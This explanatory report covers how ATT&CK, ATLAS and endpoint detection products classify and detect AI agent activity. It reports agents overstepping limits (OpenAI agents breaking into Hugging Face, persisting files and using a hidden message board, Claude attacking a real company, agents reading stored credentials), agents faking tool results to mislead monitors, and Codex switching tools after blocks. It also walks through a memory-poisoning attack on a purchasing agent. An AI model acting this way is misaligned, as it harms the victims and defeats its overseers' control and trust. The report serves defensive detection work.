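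Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE catalogues behavior rather than particular tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. On that view, ATT&CK may not need entries for the three behaviors that Anthropic's researchers found missing from it, such as chaining steps without a human.

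Version 19 also has a broader technique, Social Engineering (T1684), which covers manipulation through any channel, including email, phone calls and help desks. It is now the nearest label for what one of OpenAI's agents proposed, which was to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, though it would still be a poor fit for an honest request.

Version 20 followed on 13 October and added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. They include prompt injection, which targets the agent, and data theft through AI agents, in which an intruder uses the agent as a tool. MITRE also added an entry for a campaign in which intruders used AI to help break into Mexican government infrastructure.

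The types of record in ATT&CK have changed much less. MITRE's release notes list no new data components for Enterprise in either 2026 release. An agent's transcript would probably have to fall under Application Log Content, a broad component that covers an application's logs of its own activity. A defender could still write a rule for prompt injection, but would have to decide which parts of the transcript to collect.

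### The cost of renumbering

Version 19's largest change was to split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers weakening security tools. The split makes some labels a little easier to apply to agents. For example, a coding agent might set the antivirus program to ignore its build folder because scanning slows its work. "Defense Evasion" suggests that the agent wanted to escape notice, while "Defense Impairment" mostly describes what happened to the antivirus program. Positive Technologies says the two new tactics differ by attacker intent and that some techniques fall under both, so choosing a label can still require judging the agent's purpose.

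Under version 18 of ATT&CK, more than half of Anthropic's banned accounts had the label Impair Defenses (T1562), which MITRE has since retired. Hermes Codex, a security website, reports that T1562 merged into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and tells defenders to update any rule mapped to T1562.001, the old entry for tampering with security software. But Cymulate, a company that tests security controls, also lists new entries for disabling the Windows firewall (T1686.003) and exploiting a flaw to weaken defenses (T1687). Firewall changes used to fall under T1562 too, so the old label alone does not determine the new one.

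According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), MITRE published a crosswalk, a table that pairs old entries with new ones. Software can apply it automatically when an old entry has one successor, but an analyst has to go back to the original evidence when there are several.

A missed update to a technique's ID can make agents appear to behave better than they do. Suppose a company's dashboard shows 40 alarms a month for agents that tamper with security software, and the vendor then changes the label on its rule from T1562.001 to T1685. If the dashboard still searches for T1562.001, it will show zero alarms, although the agents are tampering as much as before.

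The change to the tactic's number is easier to overlook. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's number, TA0005, while Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112. A search for TA0005 will therefore still return results, but not everything it used to. A team that wants to compare its agents over several years should store the catalogue version with each label and keep the underlying event.

### Agents in ATLAS

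Like ATT&CK, ATLAS is organized into tactics and techniques, but it covers attacks on AI systems. Much of its recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project phase ending in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. Agents were one of its main subjects. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases.

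The table gives some of the entries in both catalogues that concern AI, with the part that the AI system plays in each.

| Catalogue | Entry | Part the AI system plays |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK 19 | Querying public AI services | Intruder's tool |
| ATT&CK 19 | Generating content | Intruder's tool |
| ATT&CK 20 | Prompt injection | Victim |
| ATT&CK 20 | Data theft through AI agents | Victim, then tool |
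| ATLAS | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Victim |
| ATLAS | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Victim |
| ATLAS | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Victim, then tool |
| ATLAS | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Victim, then tool |

None of these entries describes the agent as the source of the harm. The last one resembles what Replit's agent did to a live database, except that no adversary was involved in that incident.

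### Poisoning an agent's memory

Some ATLAS entries still help defenders find misbehavior by showing which records to check. AI Agent Context Poisoning includes a sub-technique for memory, the notes that many agents keep from one session to the next. An attacker who gets a false note into memory can influence later sessions in which the agent never reads the attacker's text.

A hypothetical purchasing agent reads a supplier's price list that contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to remember a new bank account for that supplier. Nine days later, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice.

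| Stage | Transcript | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the price list | Tool result that includes the hidden sentence | Download or file-open event |
| It saves a note | Tool call that writes the new account number to memory | Change to a memory file or database |
| A new session begins nine days later | The saved note, loaded into the prompt | Read from the memory store |
| The agent pays the invoice | Tool call with the false account number | Entry in the payment system |

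The second transcript does not contain the price list, so a reviewer who reads it alone will see an agent following its notes. The best time to catch the attack is when the agent saves the note. A rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent copies text from an outside document into memory would also flag legitimate notes, such as delivery addresses and contact names. Restricting the rule to bank details, passwords and standing permissions would reduce false alarms. If each note records the session and document it came from, an investigator can trace the payment back to the price list.

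The same rule could catch an honest mistake. Suppose an employee approves one $4,000 payment, and the agent saves a note that payments under $5,000 no longer need approval. Nobody has attacked the agent, so the ATLAS label would be wrong, but an alarm on new standing permissions would still be useful. The alarm can go to a person who checks the note before anyone decides whether the cause was a hijack or misbehavior.

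Secure AI also produced scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE plans to connect this work to Caldera, its tool for imitating intruders. Defenders could use such tests to check whether a planted instruction sets off their alarms. A test for an agent's own misbehavior is harder to build, because the tester has to get the agent to misbehave without telling it to.

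### Rogue agents and insiders

OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has a category for harm that comes from the agent. This tenth category, Rogue Agents, covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope. It concerns how the agent behaves after the problem starts, even if an outside attack caused it, so it includes both hijacked agents and agents that misbehave on their own. Most of the other categories, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, overlap with ATLAS.

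The list helps a company decide what to worry about, but "rogue agent" is too broad to write a detection rule for. It could mean an agent that copies itself to another server or one that deletes backups to save money, and these would leave different records. A defender has to break the category down into specific actions before writing rules, and ATT&CK already has entries for some of those actions.

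MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built its insider threat knowledge base from real cases of employees and contractors who misused their access, and labelled what they did with ATT&CK techniques. Like most AI agents, an insider already has a valid account and permission to use at least some of the company's systems, and so does not need to break in.

A misaligned agent is one whose aims differ from those of the people it works for. The main argument for treating it as an insider risk is that its logins are genuine, it may have information about where the valuable data is, and defenses at the edge of the network will not stop it. The usual precautions against insiders also make sense for agents. A company can give each agent only the access its job requires, have somebody else approve payments, and look for activity that does not fit the job.

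An agent can resemble an insider threat even if it has no bad intentions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has revised its guide to insider threats, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes everyday, non-malicious mistakes by people with valid credentials as the kind of risk the update addresses. SecureWorld's example, which is not in the guide, is CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. An agent that posts a log file to a public site to share it with an engineer makes a similar mistake.

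The comparison with human insiders is weaker for warning signs, because agents have no grievances, money trouble or recent resignations for investigators to look for. An employee's habits also change slowly enough to provide a baseline, while an agent may repair a website in the morning and reconcile accounts in the afternoon. And a fault in a model can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas one employee's dishonesty does not make other employees dishonest.

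Google DeepMind's TRAIT&R extends ATT&CK to cover rogue AI. In a trial on coding tasks, it flagged mostly overeager agents.

### The ten practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has the clearest official definition of misbehavior. It comes from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The agencies call such AI "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's current term.

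They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes misuse and prompt injection. The limits can be implicit, so Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company would qualify even though its prompt did not list the systems it could attack.

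The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. The break-in at Hugging Face was both. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment with its own valid account might cause only a control incident, and ATT&CK would be less help in finding it. It is less clear whether a weakened test or a false report would count as a control incident. Either could undermine human oversight, but the agencies include only significant actions.

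Two of the ten practices concern detection: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. Several of the preparation practices establish what activity an organization expects, which it must know to recognize unexpected activity.

| Preparation | What would then be unexpected | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict network access to a list of destinations, through a monitored gateway | A connection to anything else | Claude reached real companies during tests that were supposed to be offline |
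| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | Messages anywhere else | About 1,200 OpenAI agents used a hidden message board |
| Map and restrict ways for agents to persist | Files or jobs that outlast a test | OpenAI's agents stored files with an outside service |
| State the task's scope and rules in the instructions | Work on a system outside that scope | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |

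These alarms do not need a technique label. For example, a rule that allowed agents to communicate only through approved channels could have caught the message board. Such rules need upkeep, because each new tool or legitimate destination will raise false alarms until somebody adds it to the approved list.

Securing monitors addresses a problem seen in the same incidents, when OpenAI's agents faked tool results in their transcripts. The agencies also advise organizations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and a monitor that runs inside the agent's own environment is an obvious target.

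CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the guidance warns against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor agents. However, the sentence it quotes in support is a narrower instruction to have both humans and AI systems test an organization's controls before use. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring, which he attributed to the volume of data.

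Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do ask organizations to coordinate with affected parties and give outsiders a way to report incidents, but both steps are voluntary and depend on the agent's operator. A victim such as Hugging Face has its own system logs but not the agent's transcript or instructions, and it may not know that an agent is involved. To the victim, the agent is an external adversary, so ordinary ATT&CK rules fit the victim better than the operator.

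Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. The table above has a similar weakness, because its rules detect agents that leave their boundaries but would miss one that does harm within them.

### Waiting for the first incident

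MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". Basing entries on observed attacks keeps defenders from spending time on attacks that nobody has carried out, and gives them real examples to test their rules against. But an entry usually arrives after somebody has been harmed. Security researchers were discussing prompt injection by 2022, for example, and ATT&CK added it in October 2026.

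ATLAS accepts techniques earlier than ATT&CK does and labels each by maturity. The label indicates whether researchers have shown the technique to be feasible, testers have demonstrated it against a working system, or attackers have used it in a real incident. The maturity filter that Cunningham and Dotter describe lets a defender choose between emerging and mature threats. A small security team could write rules only for techniques that attackers have used, while an AI developer might want to prepare for the rest as well. Accepting techniques earlier also makes the list longer, and some entries may never matter.

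A lack of observations is no longer the main obstacle to adding agent misbehavior to ATT&CK. The 2026 break-ins are documented in more detail than many human intrusions, with timelines, transcripts and confirmed victims. Under its existing rules, MITRE could use them as examples of credential theft or lateral movement if it were willing to treat the agents as adversaries. An entry for weakening a test or hiding a failure would require a larger change, because ATT&CK would have to cover harm an agent does to the people it works for using access they gave it.

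## How endpoint detection products use ATT&amp;CK labels

Even when ATT&CK has an entry for something an agent does, a company gets an alarm only if its security software has a matching rule. Much of that software is endpoint detection, which records activity on each computer and checks it against rules. Vendors often advertise how much of ATT&CK their rules cover, but a technique counts as covered if it has a single rule, even one that catches hardly any cases.

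### Three commercial rule sets

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the ATT&CK labels on detection rules in three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They collected the rules in October 2022 and compared them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques. They left out sub-techniques because the vendors rarely used them in labels at the time.

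| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk score |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column matters because analysts tend to look at high-risk alarms first. About half of the techniques that Splunk and Elastic covered had only rules that the vendors rated low or medium risk. Carbon Black rates severity instead of risk. Its coverage fell much less, to 46 percent, when Virkud and colleagues counted only high-severity rules. Sigma, the open library of rules, covered 79 percent of techniques, but its contributors may not all check their rules to the same standard.

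The number of rules behind each label varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for running malicious code through trusted system programs (T1218), while 10 to 13 percent of techniques had one rule. One rule can also count toward several techniques. For example, a Splunk rule for PowerShell started by any of five Windows system programs carried six technique labels.

Lateral movement and exfiltration, which both mattered in the 2026 break-ins, had some of the thinnest coverage. Only two of the nine lateral movement techniques in ATT&CK at the time had rules in all three products. Only one of the nine exfiltration techniques had rules in all three, and five had no rule in any product.

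A company may also have far less coverage than its products allow. CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules, found that companies' central monitoring systems missed 79 percent of ATT&CK techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*.

### Why 53 techniques had no rule

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. To find out why, three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of those 53 techniques and agreed on likely reasons, sometimes more than one per technique.

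The most common reason techniques were left uncovered was that the suggested detection method would not work well. This applied to 21 techniques, and MITRE itself said so for 14 of them. Another 13 target systems such as cloud servers, which software on a laptop cannot observe, and 8 take place on other organizations' platforms. For 9, MITRE's advice was too vague to turn into a rule. MITRE has since rewritten its detection advice as strategies and analytics, so some of those may now be easier to cover.

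Nine techniques depend on the applications a customer uses. One is stealing an application access token (T1528), a string that lets a program use a service without a password. A vendor does not know which tokens a customer's programs should have, but a company that runs its own agents can list the tokens it has given them. It could then write the missing rule itself, so that an alarm is raised when an agent uses any other token.

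Covering all of ATT&CK would therefore be a poor goal. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding rules for the 21 techniques that are hard to detect, but customers would mostly get more false alarms.

### The same command with different labels

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors agreed on labels. They searched the rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware, hacking groups and software flaws, and found 37 that appeared in at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Nine threats had rules in all three products, but only 4 of the 141 labels for those threats appeared in all three.

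These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because two vendors may have written rules for different parts of the same attack. Rules that match the same event are better evidence of disagreement. For example, one command that sends text through a named pipe, a channel between programs, would set off rules in Carbon Black, Elastic and Splunk. Carbon Black and Elastic label it Access Token Manipulation (T1134), while Splunk labels it Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) and Create or Modify System Process (T1543). All of these labels are defensible, since the command uses a shell and can be a step toward taking over another account's access.

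In another example, Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for running `nslookup`, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Elastic classified the activity as command and control, and Splunk as exfiltration. Such disagreements could affect the monitoring of agents.

Suppose an agent is repairing a company's email and runs `nslookup -querytype=mx` to find the mail server, which both rules would match. An analyst using Elastic might first check whether an outsider was controlling the machine, while one using Splunk might check whether data had been taken. If the company used Elastic on laptops and Splunk on servers, a monthly count of suspected exfiltration would include this command only on the servers, so the agents there would look worse than laptop agents that ran the same command.

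MITRE staff who discussed the results with Virkud and colleagues knew about some of these problems, and one argued that varied labels might even be good. The researchers accept that experienced analysts can cope with the variation when a label helps to explain an alarm, but they object to adding up the labels and treating the total as a measure of security.

### Depth, robustness and precision

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a more detailed way to measure coverage, developed by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. It is based on implementations, the center's term for distinct ways of carrying out a technique. The center measures depth by implementation coverage, the fraction of a technique's known implementations that a company's rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules can detect two, the company's implementation coverage of that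 technique is 2/8.

The center used a language model to build its list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and the Atomic Red Team tests. A program called the Detection Coverage Calculator then compares the list with a company's Sigma rules. The security company SpecterOps argues in *Part 13* (2024) that a single test case is not enough to evaluate coverage because different tools can carry out the same behavior in different ways.

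Robustness is how hard it would be for an intruder to avoid a rule. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) has five levels:

| Level | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Values that change easily, such as a file name |
| 2 | A tool the intruder brings along, or activity outside the network boundary |
| 3 | A tool already on the machine, or activity inside the boundary |
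| 4 | Something that some implementations cannot do without |
| 5 | Something the technique itself cannot do without |

The score also depends on where the record comes from. An event recorded by the kernel, the core of the operating system, is harder to avoid than one an application logs about itself.

Robustness may matter even when an agent isn't trying to hide. If a command fails, a coding agent will often try another way to get the same result, and a rule that recognizes only the first command can miss the new attempt. Agents also do much of their work with already installed programs, so a level 2 rule that looks for a known hacking tool would miss a lot of what they do.

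The third measure, precision, rates how well a signal separates malicious from harmless activity. The center rates log fields in advance, so its ratings are different from the precision of a rule in use, which a company can only learn from its own alarms. An event that is rare on office computers could be routine on a machine where agents work all day, and the center's rating would be the same for both.

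Making a detection rule more robust often makes it less precise. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) recommends starting with signals that appear however someone carries out the technique, choosing those most specific to malicious behavior, and then adding exceptions for known harmless cases. The exceptions should rely on details that are hard for an intruder to fake.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published two case studies of Windows rules. The first examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs, and the center concluded that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. The second compared rules with the behavior of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and found that rules with high technique coverage can still miss some ways of carrying out those techniques and can lack robustness and precision.

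The Volt Typhoon study is more relevant to agents because the group is known for using valid accounts and programs that come with Windows, as agents often do. A defender therefore cannot rely on unfamiliar software to detect either one. However, Volt Typhoon has reasons to avoid notice that an overeager coding agent lacks, so the two could set off different rules.

### A technique covered by one rule

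Feffer illustrates implementations with Scheduled Task (T1053.005), the technique of setting Windows to run a program later. Someone can do this with the `schtasks.exe` command, an XML file describing the task, PowerShell, or a direct change to the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

In this invented example, a company's agents create 440 scheduled tasks in a month, 40 of them without permission. The company is choosing between two detection rules. The command rule matches commands that run `schtasks.exe` and name the program to be scheduled. The event rule uses the Windows Security log, which can record each task that the Task Scheduler service registers.

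| How the agent creates the task | Unauthorized | Authorized | Command rule | Event rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `schtasks.exe` with the program named | 6 | 100 | Alarm | Alarm |
| `schtasks.exe` with an XML file | 3 | 80 | No alarm | Alarm |
| PowerShell | 30 | 220 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Direct change to the Registry | 1 | 0 | No alarm | No alarm |

Either rule would turn the box for T1053.005 green on a heat map, a chart that uses color to show which techniques are covered. The command rule detects one of the four implementations but only 6 of the 40 unauthorized tasks, a detection rate of 15 percent. It also raises an alarm on 100 of the 400 authorized tasks, a false positive rate of 25 percent. The event rule detects 39 of the 40 unauthorized tasks but raises an alarm on every authorized task, a false positive rate of 100 percent.

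Implementation coverage is more informative than the green box, but it gives each method equal weight. The command rule's score of 1/4 makes it look better than it is at this company, where agents mostly use PowerShell. A company could correct for this by weighting each method by how often its own agents use it.

The event rule would be the better starting point if the company could remove most of the rule's false alarms, for example by comparing each new task with a list of tasks that employees have approved.

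### False alarms in the ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE also tests commercial products in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Testers imitate known attackers on a network that a vendor's product is monitoring, and MITRE publishes what the product detected or blocked. According to *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by the research firm Forrester, the 2024 round introduced background noise and tracked false positives. Forrester considers the noise and the number of alarms especially useful for judging the detection results.

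William Booth, who ran the 2024 evaluations, said some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*. Such a product would be more likely to react to a harmless test action than to a step in the attack, which a count of the techniques it covers would not show.

MITRE (2025) published its latest evaluation results on 10 December 2025. The round included its first imitation of an attack on cloud systems. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity in one test. Blocking harmless activity is worse than raising a false alarm about it, since blocking can stop an employee or an agent from finishing legitimate work.

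MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker tampered with the trust settings of a login service, because the attack was hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. An agent that manages user accounts would pose the same difficulty.

Vendors sometimes present the results in less detail. CrowdStrike (2025) advertised 100 percent detection, 100 percent protection and zero false positives in the 2025 round. This is better evidence than coverage, because the product had to react to actual attacks and leave harmless activity alone, but it applies only to the attacks and harmless actions in that test. In the 2024 round, vendors had a day to change their settings or add rules before a retest, so a perfect final score could depend on changes made after the first attempt.

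A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90 percent ATT&CK coverage to mean they were 90 percent secure.

### What shared labels are still good for

A heat map is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that a company is safe. If no rule is labeled with a technique, a defender has a good reason to check whether anything would detect it. An existing rule may still detect it under a different label, because vendors can label the same activity differently.

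The Western Australian government's security operations center uses ATT&CK in this way. Its *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* is a high-level self-assessment that covers both an organization's detection rules and the records it collects. For agents, the records may be more urgent, because a rule can't detect anything without the records it checks.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* suggests using results from the Evaluations to see where a product is weak and where a company needs other tools, such as network or email security.

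Shared labels make incidents easier to compare. If two companies report that an agent used remote services to reach another machine (T1021), each can look up the same entry and search its own logs for similar activity. The comparison works best when one team labels both incidents by the same rules, or when the companies exchange the commands and events as well as the labels.

To estimate how well its rules detect misbehavior, a company needs to test them on its own agents. It could have an agent on an isolated machine read a decoy password file, create an unapproved task and log in to a forbidden server, each in several ways, and count how many attempts raise an alarm. To measure false alarms, it would also need to run the same rules on a few weeks of ordinary sessions that people have checked.

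## Coding agents that set off endpoint detection rules

Ordinary work by coding agents already sets off endpoint rules written for intruders. The most detailed examples are in *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the endpoint security company Sophos. It covers seven days of activity started by Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and similar agents on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Sophos does not call any of this activity malicious, although in some cases it could not tell what the agent was trying to do.

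### A week of hits on Windows machines

Sophos has blocking rules, which stop the action they match, and silent rules, which let the action continue but record it so it can be grouped with related events.

| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Below 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Below 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Below 4.1% | 34.0% |

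Sophos attributes the silent hits to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing command lines that resemble an intruder's. An agent can therefore trigger a silent hit under the command and control tactic without an outsider directing the machine.

A further 4.1 percent of blocking hits came from a separate protection feature that stopped agents from running programs with a low reputation score. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious. Coding agents often build new programs, and a file that nobody has seen before does not yet have a good reputation.

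The percentages are shares of hits, counted per machine. Sophos does not report how many agent sessions ran without a hit, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate from them. The counts may also be small, since the published shares of blocking hits are consistent with a total of only 73, with 41 for credential access and 21 for execution. Larger totals would fit too, but Sophos says the shift in what its rules catch is "not large yet".

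The data cover one vendor, one operating system and one week, and Sophos calls them a first pass. Sophos used command lines and process trees to infer which activity was harmless, and it does not report asking any users what they had told their agents to do.

### Four matches

The most common credential rule accounted for 42.6 percent of the blocking hits in its category. It detects programs that use Windows' Data Protection API, which encrypts and decrypts secrets for a user's account, to unlock a browser's stored passwords or other login data. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was operating a browser with a skill from GStack, a set of add-on skills for coding agents. The skill started a helper program, which started PowerShell, which decrypted the browser's data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless browser automation, but it is the behavior the rule was written to detect, because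 an intruder would decrypt the same data to log in as the victim.

Sophos wrote another rule more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell that disguised its commands with an unusual way of formatting text. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, apparently without trying to hide anything. Sophos has changed the rule to reduce these false alarms.

In the third example, Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site, using certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also download files. A rule blocked the attempt, and Codex tried again a second later with a different save location. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to bitsadmin, a Windows tool for transferring files, which another rule blocked. Both rules exist because intruders often download malware with tools already on the machine.

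The names of the two rules begin with "Lateral" and "Exec", so the same download produced one hit labelled lateral movement and one labelled execution. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk account. A monitor that weighted lateral movement heavily for this reason, and used Sophos's rule names to identify it, would give a high score to an agent that was installing Python.

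Cursor produced the fourth match when it used PowerShell to put a script in the Windows startup folder. Windows runs the contents of that folder whenever the user logs in, which makes it a common place for malware. The script's file name referred to an application called EZConvert. The user may have wanted the application to open automatically, but Sophos could not confirm this without the script's contents.

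### Harmless actions and risky ones

Sophos expects to tune some rules for known agents and keep others as they are, because some actions are risky whether a person or an agent performs them. The PowerShell formatting rule is a good candidate for tuning, since the formatting itself isn't dangerous. Sophos considers that defenders have good reason to flag the actions in the other three examples, which are decrypting browser credentials, writing to the startup folder and cycling through download tools, so these may be worth an alarm even when the agent's activity is benign.

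An agent can expose secrets even when its purpose is harmless. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes an agent on a Mac that needed one login token but copied the entire keychain, where macOS stores passwords, into a temporary file. For a short time, other programs might have been able to read every secret in that file.

The Hacker News (2026) would divide the rules slightly differently. It would keep rules about credentials strict but treat repeated downloads as noise that defenders can usually reduce, for example by checking the download site's reputation. That seems reasonable for the Codex case, because a rule can check that the file comes from python.org. It is much harder to check why an agent is trying to access someone's browser passwords.

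In another Sophos example, Claude Code was running with an option that skips requests for permission. It closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough for an analyst to call the customer. Whether this was misbehavior depends on the user's request, which only the transcript would show. Claude was following instructions if the user had asked it to recover a forgotten password, but it had probably gone well beyond them if the user had asked it to repair a web page.

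Some credential reads are routine. Elastic notes that Claude Code normally reads its own login token from the Mac keychain, so a rule that flagged every keychain read would flag agents that were only logging in to their own service.

### Trying another method after a block

According to Sophos, changing methods after a block used to distinguish an active intruder from a simple script. A script that relied on certutil would fail when a rule blocked it, while a person would read the error and try something else. Analysts could therefore treat a change of tool as a sign that a person was carrying out the attack.

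Coding agents also read errors and try another method. On a developer's laptop, a switch from certutil to bitsadmin could now come from a human intruder, an intruder's agent, a hijacked agent or a legitimate agent trying to install Python. The switch remains a useful warning on a machine where no agent should be running, such as a payroll server.

It may also help detect misbehavior, depending on what the agent knew. If Codex saw only a general download error, trying another tool was ordinary troubleshooting. If it saw a message that company policy forbade the download, it was working around that policy. Sophos gives the times of the blocks but not the messages Codex received.

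A company could make this signal more informative by having its security software return a clear refusal, such as "Company policy blocks this download. Ask the user before trying another method." Further attempts would then be much harder to excuse as troubleshooting.

### Evidence from other vendors

Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells software that sorts security alerts, and reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers. Around 73,000 of them, or 0.43 percent, involved AI tools. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose nearly eightfold between February and June 2026.

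Fishbein classed 94.1 percent of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8 percent as genuine risks and 0.02 percent as real attacks. The risks include agents that run without asking for permission or make a laptop reachable from the internet. The real attacks, which would be about 15 alerts, were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and none came from an organization's own agent.

These figures are shares of alerts, so they describe precision rather than the false positive rate. They also depend on Intezer's judgment of what counts as noise, and Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that companies receive too many alerts. Its automated system was less certain at the time and judged only 79.8 percent of the same alerts benign.

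Severity ratings were a poor guide to real threats. One detection at a single customer produced 55 percent of all alerts rated critical. The alerts indicated that someone was moving tools between machines, but a coding agent was using a Windows program to unpack files while setting up a working environment.

Fishbein also describes a more worrying case, in which Cursor used a known credential-theft method to copy a program's memory to a file. Cursor was probably debugging. Developers do copy a crashed program's memory, but copying the memory of the Windows login process could expose passwords. Fishbein does not say which program's memory Cursor copied, and treats the action as a serious credential risk either way.

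CrowdStrike, another endpoint vendor, has published a figure that is harder to interpret because two of its announcements describe it differently. *AIDR* (2026) says that agents on monitored machines trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate that people do. In the other announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) says that agent-triggered leads grew 2.5 times as fast as human-triggered ones, which could be true even if people still triggered most leads.

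A lead is also far from a confirmed threat. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives figures of more than 14 million leads a day and about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. In one of the agent cases CrowdStrike describes, an agent tried to complete a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files on a public file-sharing site.

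### An experiment with known answers

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code in Linux containers. Unlike the vendors, they knew which sessions were harmless. In the malicious sessions, the agent encountered a tampered tool or planted instructions, or the user asked for something harmful.

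King and colleagues then applied default rules from Falco, a widely used open-source detection program for Linux. They adapted the rules that their records could support. Every session matched at least one rule, so the detection rate and the false positive rate were both 100 percent.

| Rule | Harmless sessions that matched | Malicious sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
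| Creating a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| Starting a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Connecting to an unusual network port | 4.6% | 13.4% |

Falco's default rules are designed for servers that do the same few jobs all day, where a new shell is unusual. Claude Code starts a shell to run commands, creates hidden temporary files, and opens system account files while loading software libraries. The result comes from the default rules, which a company would normally adjust before relying on them.

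Counting how many different rules a session matched barely helped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the count scored about 0.57. Detectors that the researchers trained on the same kind of records scored between 0.73 and 0.92, even on types of attack missing from their training data. The records therefore contained useful evidence that the default rules could not separate from normal agent activity.

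Names and addresses were an important part of that evidence for the best of these detectors. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when King and colleagues trained and tested it on records that hid outside network addresses and most temporary file names. None of the experiment's threat models covered an agent that broke its user's limits without outside influence, so the scores may not hold for misbehavior.

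### Exempting the agent or keeping the rule

The simplest way to stop these alarms is to exempt the agent and every program it starts, but this would also hide misuse, hijacks and misbehavior. If Sophos did this for Claude Code, GStack could decrypt browser data without interruption. A malicious package that Claude installed could do the same, because the exemption would also cover the package's setup script.

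Tracing a change to an agent does not show whether the change was legitimate. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared 21 successful attacks with 21 matching sessions that contained no attack. Process records correctly traced the activity to the agent in all 42 sessions, so this attribution did not distinguish the attacks from the other sessions.

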